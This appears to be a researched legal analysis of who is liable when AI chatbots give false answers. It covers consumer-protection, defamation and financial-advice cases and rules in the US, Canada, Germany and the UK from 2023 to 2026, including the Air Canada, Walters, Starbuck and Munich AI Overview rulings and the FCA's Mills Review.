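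The SEC's leaders say they have chosen to concentrate on fraud. In its 2025 results, reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency criticised its previous leadership for pursuing "novel legal theories" and said that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. It has also focused on individuals, who were defendants in about nine-tenths of the standalone actions the new leadership brought in fiscal 2025, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results and Priorities Fiscal Year 2025*.

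These priorities suit a case like Nate's better than one like Betterment's, in which the SEC charged only the company and did not find that anyone had lied. But the SEC still brings cases based on carelessness or poor disclosure. WilmerHale noted that the agency continues to enforce its conduct and compliance rules, and Zoe's settlement is an example.

The SEC seems to be becoming more active on AI. In July, Nicodemus (2026) suggested in *By creating a new AI and exams position* that a new SEC post for AI and examinations might lead to more enforcement of the marketing rule, which the agency had used against Titan. In October, David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to their investors. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said, according to EconoTimes.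 Reuters did not name any company under review. Woodcock is also looking for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

### A robot lawyer that nobody had tested

Nearly all of these cases, like Woodcock's remarks about disclosure, concern what companies say about their systems. Delphia, Rimar and Nate misdescribed their technology, and Zoe misdescribed how it made referrals. Robinhood's prompts came from its software, but Massachusetts objected to their effect on customers, not their accuracy. None of these American regulators charged a company because its software had told a customer something false. The Second Circuit had made the same distinction in *Vartuli*, where the fraud was in AVCO's advertisements, not in the program's signals.

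Among the SEC's robo-adviser cases, Betterment's trade emails come closest to a false statement made by software. The software sent out the false claim that the service worked "every day", but a person had written that sentence in advance. Until recently, most investment software produced trades and figures, and a bad trade is not a false statement. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so it can make many false statements of fact.

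The FTC came closer to this problem with DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Its chatbot drafted legal documents, and the company promised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The FTC finalised the order in early 2025. It bars DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs as well as a professional.

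Under its law against deceptive practices, the FTC judges a claim by how it would affect a reasonable consumer, so it did not have to prove intent. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it, so DoNotPay's claim was deceptive whether or not the FTC found a defective document. The SEC had reasoned similarly about Aegon, whose advertising implied that its untested models worked.

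This gives regulators an indirect way to deal with false answers. If a company advertises that its assistant is as reliable as a financial planner, each wrong answer becomes evidence against the advertisement, much as the losses of AVCO's customers were evidence against its advertising. But this works only if the company has made such a claim, so regulators couldn't use it against a developer that promises nothing about accuracy and warns users to check every answer, even if its assistant makes the same mistakes.

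## Chatbots that gave false answers: court rulings and US deception law, 2023 to 2026

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's answer can sue over that answer, regardless of what the company advertised. Jake Moffatt did this after Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers.

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions at the regular price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that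 the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the difference.

Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal theory, so Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Moffatt had proved all five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
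- The chatbot's statement was misleading.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
- The reliance caused a loss, since Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Rivers gave little reasoning for the finding of negligence. He pointed out that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. He did not describe how a careful airline would have tested a chatbot. He relied mostly on the error itself as proof of carelessness, which brings the decision close to strict liability.

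Air Canada also argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot simply part of the airline's website.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two arithmetic errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

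The case is famous for such a small one. Business Law Today noted that it is not a court decision, and Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as a small step from older law on pre-programmed tools. It may be even less of a step than that, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. A person could have written the false answer in advance, as someone at Betterment wrote its trade emails. The airline also relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could have protected it.

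Air Canada was answering its own customer about its own fares. If ChatGPT had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, Moffatt would have found it harder to establish that its developer, OpenAI, owed a duty of care, because OpenAI was not selling the ticket.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation over an answer that ChatGPT gave to somebody else. Defamation law protects the reputation of the person a statement describes, whereas the kind of claim Moffatt brought protects the person who relied on the statement.

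In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it. After more questions, it described a case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which Alan Gottlieb sued Walters for embezzling the foundation's money. No such case existed, as Walters pointed out in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious from the start. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it.

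In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasoning on each ground.

She held first that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating actual facts. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it sometimes produced fiction. He also knew that the version he was using had no information from after the real lawsuit began.

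Walters also failed to prove negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or of how OpenAI fell short. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. The judge answered that this would impose strict liability, making a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took".

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is close to the scienter that section 206(1) requires of investment advisers. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut him. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had never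 asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Walters would have lost under almost any reading of the law, so his case is weak evidence of how a plaintiff with real losses and a better expert would fare. Goldman thought the reasoning on negligence might favour the largest companies. If courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always meet a standard it sets itself, while smaller developers may not.

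Moffatt's and Walters's cases ended differently more because of the evidence than because the tribunal and the court disagreed about chatbots. Air Canada did not show that it had taken care, and the tribunal found that it had not. In Georgia, the judge expected Walters to prove carelessness, and Walters made little effort to do so. Someone who sues over a wrong tax answer under a negligence rule would therefore need to show what testing or correction a competent developer would have done.

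### Complaints that a company did not act on

The judge in Georgia found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he repeatedly told Google about its chatbot's errors.

In April 2025, Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had wrongly placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The parties settled four months later, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. That October, he sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025. The alleged statements included accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and a shooting. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

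Starbuck first complained to Google in December 2023, when he posted on X about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee emailed him, tried to fix the problem and resigned two months later. He also wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements.

In July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* proceed. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could possibly win. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the chatbot's output, and that if those people then did nothing, this would be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck will eventually have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice. Showing that the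 company as a whole had the information is not enough.

Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have corrected the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to explain this in his complaint. Courts are likely to face the question again, because an engineer cannot delete a false sentence from a language model the way an editor can delete one from a website. A company can often stop a chatbot from answering questions about a named person. But if the chatbot sometimes gets pension rules wrong, blocking every question about pensions would be much harder.

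Starbuck also offers the chatbot's own statements as evidence. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and to having an "engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines such admissions as a way of proving actual malice. Adams called the theory sensational, but until the parties had exchanged evidence, she would not rule out that the AI could understand its own design and report it accurately. That assumption is generous, because a chatbot that invents criminal records can also invent a confession. Google can check its own records to see how many people saw each statement, and the letters are much better evidence of what Google knew.

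A lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may be a better test of negligence. Google's AI had stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, although the government had never sued it. Customers who cancelled contracts in late 2024 told the company they had found the claim through Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Unlike Riehl, these customers apparently believed what they read and acted on it.

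Wolf River sued in March 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 because Google had applied too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). If the state court treats Wolf River as a private figure rather than a public one, the company will have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses.

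In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google because an AI summary had falsely identified him as a convicted sex offender. He ended the case in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), so no court ruled on who is liable for such a summary.

### German courts treat the answer as the company's own

In Germany, people have obtained court orders against false answers without proving that anyone was careless. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, gave a user a list of German organisations that depended heavily on state money, including Campact, a campaign group that denied receiving any. In September, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. xAI had a chance to defend the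 claim but offered no evidence, so the court did not have to weigh a serious defence.

Google defended itself more fully in Munich. In January 2026 two related publishers found that searching for the name of their online shop with "Betrugsmasche", German for a fraud scheme, produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes for some searches. Google's search box had suggested the second word. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It cited a law firm's warning that was about another company and did not mention the publishers. They complained to Google on 2 February, by letter and through its online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text.

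In May, LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich, rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and that a search engine is liable only once it knows of an obvious violation. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it connected the publishers with companies that none of the linked pages connected them with. A search engine cannot check every page it lists, but Google could compare its own summary with the linked pages. The court also noted that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the websites it cited had never made the accusation.

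The court applied a German rule that anyone who directly causes such an infringement must stop, regardless of fault. It thought a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained.

Both German orders were interim injunctions, which forbid a company from repeating a statement, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Neither awarded damages, which normally require fault under German law. Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

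A court in Frankfurt had earlier refused an injunction to plastic surgeons who objected to an AI Overview about a medical procedure. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court found that the text was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview.

### How much a warning protects the company

Almost every AI company warns users that its assistant can make mistakes. Judges have disagreed about how much these warnings matter, partly because the warnings and their readers differed from case to case.

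| Case | What users could see | How the court or tribunal treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | A link to the correct rule | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| Walters | Repeated warnings about errors | A reader like Riehl would not have taken the answer as fact |
| Starbuck | Warnings, according to Google | The judge postponed the question until she had evidence |
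| Hamburg | Grok's own claim that its answers were based on facts | The claim led users to trust it more |
| Munich | An AI label and links to sources | Users had no reason to check a self-contained answer |

According to AEI, OpenAI's terms told users to evaluate answers for accuracy and not to treat them as their only source of truth. AEI thought the *Walters* ruling would encourage companies to be open about their products' flaws, but it could equally encourage them to print one general warning and do nothing more. Goldman observed that if such warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this type are pointless.

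The ruling probably doesn't go that far. The judge relied on what Riehl himself knew as well as on what OpenAI had told him. A first-time user who asks an assistant about a savings account and gets a confident answer is in a different position. In Delaware, Adams wanted to know what Google's warning said, how prominent it was and whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. She also noted that Google had cited no case on how a warning would counter a claim that a company deliberately built its AI to lie.

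In Munich, Google argued that people know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German law already protects people from a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that an overview would be far less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and read all the sources. But it also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be wrong, so a prominent warning beside the answer might have helped Google's defence more.

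Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the argument that users were warned about errors to weaken as assistants improve and people come to rely on them at work. This seems right, and it means that a developer whose assistant is usually correct may find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed a false answer. Tedone also doubts that Walters would have won in England, because a claimant there must show serious harm to his reputation, and the only person who read the false statement did not believe it.

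As in *Robare*, a general warning would do little for a developer that has already confirmed a particular false answer.

### Section 230 and the model's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has protected American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

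Neither American ruling on chatbot defamation decided whether section 230 covers an AI's answers. OpenAI won in Georgia on other grounds, and Google did not include section 230 among its three arguments in Delaware. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes its own text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside the protection. His remark has no legal force, but it fits the wording of the statute.

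A developer could argue that a language model only recombines what other people have written, but this defence is weak in *Gottlieb v. Walters* because nobody else had ever made that accusation. The defence is stronger if the assistant accurately repeats somebody else's mistake. Suppose a bank's web page wrongly advertises a savings rate of 5 percent. An assistant that quotes the page and links to it is passing on the bank's information. If the page says 4 percent and the assistant reports 5, the assistant introduced the error, and it is hard to see who else could have provided it.

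### *Garcia* on speech and defective products

The First Amendment might protect an AI company even if section 230 does not. A federal judge in Florida considered this possibility in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with AI personas on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker and Google, which had ties to it, for negligence, defective design and deceptive practices, among other claims.

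Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case against Character Technologies, which had argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She was not prepared to hold that they were at that stage, which left the question open. The Second Circuit had reasoned differently in *Vartuli*, where the outcome depended on how customers were meant to use the program's words.

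Conway also allowed the product liability claims, which in many American states can succeed without proof of carelessness. But she allowed them only so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as weak age checks, and not the ideas or expressions within it. This distinction makes *Garcia* less useful to someone given a wrong answer about tax. A complaint only that the answer was false concerns expression, so the user would have to argue that the design was at fault, for example because the developer let the assistant state tax rates without looking them up.

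The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

### What counts as deception under the FTC Act

A regulator does not need to fit a false answer into defamation or product liability. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement what it has to show for deception:

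- There was a representation, omission or practice that was likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices about a product or service.

As in DoNotPay's case, the FTC does not have to prove intent or carelessness, or find a customer who was actually misled.

Suppose a tax-software company's chatbot tells a customer that she can file her return for free, and the company then charges her $60. The answer was false, she had good reason to believe the company about its own prices, and price is clearly material. It should not matter that no employee wrote the answer. The case is less clear if a general-purpose assistant gives her the wrong deadline for a pension contribution. Its developer could argue that she had seen the warnings and should have checked, and that it was not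 selling her a pension. The FTC would also be unlikely to sue over one wrong answer unless it was part of a pattern that the developer knew about and did not fix.

The customer could not bring the case herself because only the FTC can enforce the Act, but most states have similar laws that let consumers sue. Banks are outside the FTC's authority under section 5.

The FTC has become more cautious about blaming companies for what their AI writes. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose software could turn a few words from a user into a product review with invented details. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr complaint concerned text that customers might use to deceive other people, whereas DoNotPay had made a false promise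 about its own chatbot.

### The executive order on "truthful outputs"

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order meant to limit state regulation of AI. It gave the FTC's chairman until 11 March 2026 to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to AI models, including when it overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs".

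The order's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The order claimed that this law might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. The legal theory seems to be that a company deceives its customers if it changes a true answer to comply with a state law, so the state is requiring what federal law forbids.

A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not bind courts. The FTC Act has no clause that expressly overrides state law, so a judge would have to find a real conflict between the Act and the state law. A company could often avoid such a conflict by telling users what it had changed and why, since they would then be less likely to be misled. It is also unclear what "truthful" means for much of what these systems produce. A forecast that an applicant has a 12 percent chance of defaulting on a loan is not true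 or false in the way that a statement about an airline's bereavement fares is.

The theory could also help people who complain about false answers, but only if a model's output counts as a representation by the company to its customers. A false output on a material point would then be a false representation by the company.

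## Financial regulators and general-purpose assistants, 2025 to 2026

The FTC can act against deception on almost any subject, but most of a financial regulator's powers apply only to companies that carry on a particular activity, such as advising people on investments. If an assistant's answers about money do not legally count as advice, its developer does not need authorisation, owes users no fiduciary duty and is not subject to the negligence rules that the SEC used against Wealthfront and Betterment.

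In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users, at first only in the United States, could connect their financial accounts through Plaid, which links bank accounts to other apps. The insurer Aviva and the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket have also launched apps inside ChatGPT. These examples come from *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that Britain's FCA commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors.

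Users could always ask an assistant whether it is better in general to pay off a credit card or invest. Once a user has connected her financial accounts, she can ask what she should do, and the assistant can base its answer on her actual debts, savings and spending.

The companies' terms of use have not always matched what their products can do. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy barred users from seeking tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was involved. Its examples were legal and medical advice, but many countries also require a licence for personal investment advice. A term like this restricts the user but does not settle whether the company itself is giving advice.

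### How accurate the answers are

The British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools in November 2025. It asked them 40 questions on subjects that included money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts graded the answers for accuracy and other qualities, such as usefulness.

| Tool | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 70% |
| Gemini | 69% |
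| Copilot | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 64% |
| Meta AI | 55% |

An accurate answer could lose marks for being unclear or unhelpful, so ChatGPT's score does not mean that 36 percent of its answers were false. The scores also cover every subject, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of money advice.

In one of the money questions, Which? deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. It asked how to invest an allowance of £25,000, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot answered without correcting the figure, so a user who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. Asked about claiming a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government site but also to companies that charge for the service.

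Mills counted more than 20 frontier models released between late 2025 and July 2026, so most people now use different models from the ones Which? tested. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but we cannot tell from the old score how many fewer.

There is less evidence on how much money people lose. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with an interest in showing that people need professionals. The losses were self-reported, and a loss does not prove that the advice was wrong, since a sensible investment can fall in value.

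### The Mills Review

The FCA published Mills's review on 6 July 2026. He drew on 140 written submissions, a consumer survey and focus groups. He concluded that the existing rules were broadly sound for firms the FCA already regulates, and that general-purpose assistants were putting pressure on the regulatory perimeter.

In Britain, a company needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, by way of business, whether it is a bank or, in Mills's example, a dentist. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, sets this regulatory perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

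Mills described five roles that a person can have when using AI, and judged how well the rules would work in each.

| The person's role | What the AI does | Effect on the perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | The rules work |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the person | AI outside the perimeter starts to influence choices |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Personal recommendations resemble regulated advice |
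| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Unregulated services may do the same job as regulated ones |
| Observer | Acts within limits that the person has set | The perimeter may miss the companies with most influence |

Mills was asked to look ahead to 2030 and beyond, but a user whose assistant can see her accounts and tell her what to do is already a "consultant" user. Insurance Journal (2026) reported his view that a chatbot's personal recommendations could blur the boundary, and that continuous, adaptive ones might start to look like regulated advice.

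Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that the review should be finished in that time. It would examine how people use assistants for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Lawyers would look at how the existing rules apply to a conversation. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend a new perimeter to the government or leave things as they are. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, by Kirk, Toms and colleagues, emphasised that Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now.

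Mills saw a strong case for letting people use these tools. Only about 9 percent of British consumers take traditional financial advice, and £300 billion is held in accounts that pay little interest. If developers had to meet an adviser's obligations, some might block questions about money, and many of the people who lost access could not afford an adviser.

Regulated firms complained to Mills that the current situation is unfair. Under the targeted support scheme, an authorised firm can make a recommendation to a group of customers with similar circumstances, such as people who hold a lot of cash and no investments. It can't tailor that recommendation to one customer without giving full regulated advice. An assistant outside the regulatory perimeter can tailor its answer to anyone who describes their finances. Loosening the rules for regulated firms could reduce this unfairness, and Mills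 suggested that the FCA reconsider those rules if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors.

Mills was also concerned about how developers will make money. An assistant might rank products by commission or paid placement, as Trivago did with hotel rooms, and could become established before any financial regulator had authority over it. British rules on arranging deals and promoting investments might apply to some of these practices even if the assistant's words are not advice. He wanted the perimeter review to cover those rules too.

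Mills recommended that, in the longer term, the FCA ask for more power over companies it does not authorise. One route is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can subject an activity to FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. Another is to let the FCA enforce general consumer law directly under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, as the Competition and Markets Authority does now. That law already prohibits misleading practices outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter, but Mills cited the Law Commission's finding that its effectiveness against AI harms can depend on the context.

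### The FCA's answer in October 2026

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, explained the regulator's position on 19 October in a speech called *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, but thinks a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

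This distinction rests on how a company presents its product. Suppose a start-up takes a developer's model, calls it "Your Pension Adviser" and sells it to the public. The start-up would probably need authorisation, while the developer could offer the same model under its own name without authorisation. This is partly reasonable, because people are more likely to rely on something sold as an adviser. The Second Circuit also relied on AVCO's marketing when it decided how to treat the signals from Recurrence. But if a user of each product received the same wrong answer and lost the same amount, only the start-up's customer would have the protections of financial regulation.

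The distinction is also becoming harder to draw. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but OpenAI built the account links for personal finance. If OpenAI offers them in Britain, the FCA will have to decide whether to classify the whole assistant or only that feature.

Rusu asked developers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to explain the limits of their models' financial information and advice (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The request is not a rule, and EconoTimes noted that it had no deadline.

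A useful disclaimer would have to tell users both that the assistant can make mistakes and that they cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and regulated firms for free. The usual warning covers only the first. A better one might read: "No financial regulator oversees this answer, and the ombudsman cannot help if it is wrong." Even a good disclaimer will lose its effect if it appears under every answer that mentions money. AVCO's customers read the required warning and dismissed it as a formality.

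Developers have their own reason to agree to the request, because a clearer disclaimer could protect them as well as users. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

The FCA does not intend to go much further. Rusu said its answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026). Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite its risks (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Mills's advice to ask the government for new powers, although he meant that for the longer term.

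For authorised firms, by contrast, the FCA relies on its existing rules and plans no extra regulations for AI. It holds them responsible for AI services they buy from others, EconoTimes reported. If a bank puts a developer's model in its app and the model misdescribes a savings account, the bank has to answer to the FCA for the mistake. On 24 November the regulator published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as for firms. The FCA evidently hopes to influence some companies it does not authorise.

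### What users think protects them

The FCA's case for disclaimers rests partly on two surveys, whose results the press has sometimes confused.

| | July 2026 survey | April 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them | 5,026 UK consumers with a day-to-day bank account |
| Use of AI | About 80% of the less experienced investors had used it for help with investing | 20% would probably or definitely use AI that acts on its own within set limits |
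| Knowledge of protections | 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated | 40% knew that they would have no formal route to recourse |

The figures are from EconoTimes. The FCA said that Yonder Consulting carried out the April survey and set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability so that the sample would resemble British consumers. The July survey was much smaller and covered only people interested in investing, so its 80 percent figure can't be generalized to the public.

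The April survey asked respondents about a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool gave advice about investment options, and 40 percent correctly said there would be no formal recourse. Grice instead reported that 40 percent of young investors wrongly believed the FCA regulates chatbots, which seems to combine this survey with another. Professional Adviser described the 40 percent as a share of people who use AI for advice, though the question was about a hypothetical scenario.

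The other 60 percent could not identify the correct answer, though some of them may have been unsure rather than expecting compensation. About 26 percent of consumers told Mills's researchers that they trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice.

Mills found that people were most eager to let AI decide for them when choices felt complex or important, as with debt, pensions and investments, but trusted it more readily for cheaper products and when mistakes would matter less. People may therefore most want help with the decisions they least trust AI to make. If they become less wary as assistants improve, more of them will use AI for decisions where an error could be very expensive.

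### Whether assistants already break British law

Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, thinks the FCA may have misread the existing regulatory perimeter. In August, he challenged its published position that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice (Fatchett, 2026, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*). He pointed out that the FCA accepts that people use these systems to make investment decisions, and has warned that the answers may be misleading, inaccurate or outdated. He and his colleagues tested the FCA's position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He acknowledged "genuine legal complications".

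The wording of the law supports his view more than the FCA's public statements might suggest. Under the Regulated Activities Order of 2001, advising on investments means advising someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018, most authorised firms have counted as doing this only when they make a personal recommendation. But the wider definition still applies to companies without authorisation, which include the main AI developers. If an assistant tells a user that shares in a named company are a good purchase, its answer could be advice under the Order even if it has no information about her.

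Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, though a company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. The law also makes agreements that involve unauthorised advice unenforceable against the customer, so she may be able to get her money back and claim compensation for her loss.

Developers could reply that much of what people ask about money does not concern a particular investment. Telling someone that shares tend to beat cash over 20 years is generic advice, and so is helping with a budget. The law also covers only companies that carry on the business of giving investment advice, and a developer could argue that its business is to supply an assistant that will discuss anything. Mills wanted the perimeter review to examine how this test applies to general-purpose tools. Some developers might also rely on an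 exclusion for overseas companies that customers approach of their own accord.

The most important reply is that the developer is not in the advice business, but this becomes weaker as companies add financial features. A developer that merely fails to stop its assistant from discussing shares can reasonably make this argument. It would be much harder for a company that invites users to connect their investment accounts and ask what to do.

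Rusu and Woodroffe explained why the FCA does not want a larger remit, but Fatchett complains that its present remit may already cover assistants. If he is right, the FCA could act without new legislation, and would have to choose between enforcing the existing law and asking the Treasury to exempt assistants from it. A court could also consider the question before the FCA does, if a user who lost money sued a developer for giving unauthorised advice.

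### Whether an assistant's developer is an adviser in the United States

No American court appears to have decided whether the developer of a general-purpose assistant is an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act's definition requires compensation, a business of advising others, and advice about securities. The SEC's staff explained how they interpreted each part in 1987 guidance written mainly for financial planners and pension consultants.

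Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for an assistant, connects her accounts and asks what to do with $10,000 of savings. The staff's guidance suggests treating four possible answers as follows.

| The assistant's answer | Is it specific investment advice? |
|---|---|
| Pay off your credit card | No, because it does not concern securities |
| Keep some in cash and put the rest into securities | Probably not, because it is too general |
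| Put 60 percent into share funds and 40 percent into bond funds | Probably, because it recommends particular categories of securities |
| Buy this named index fund | Yes |

The staff consider someone to be in the business of advising if she gives specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions, even if advising is not her main business. A popular assistant probably gives such advice every day, so its developer would easily meet this test.

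The staff also interpret compensation to mean any economic benefit, even if the client pays no separate fee for the advice. A monthly subscription would probably count. A free assistant is a harder case, but its developer might still receive compensation if advertisers or fund companies pay it when users ask about investments.

The developer could object that this reading would cover almost anyone who sells access to information. The subscriber pays the same $20 whether she asks about index funds or recipes, and Congress in 1940 was thinking of people who advise clients for a living. The SEC staff's guidance does not bind a court, and since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to defer even to the SEC's own reading of an ambiguous statute.

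The Act excludes lawyers and certain other professionals, but not software companies, so a developer cannot rely on that exclusion just because most of its users ask about subjects other than finance.
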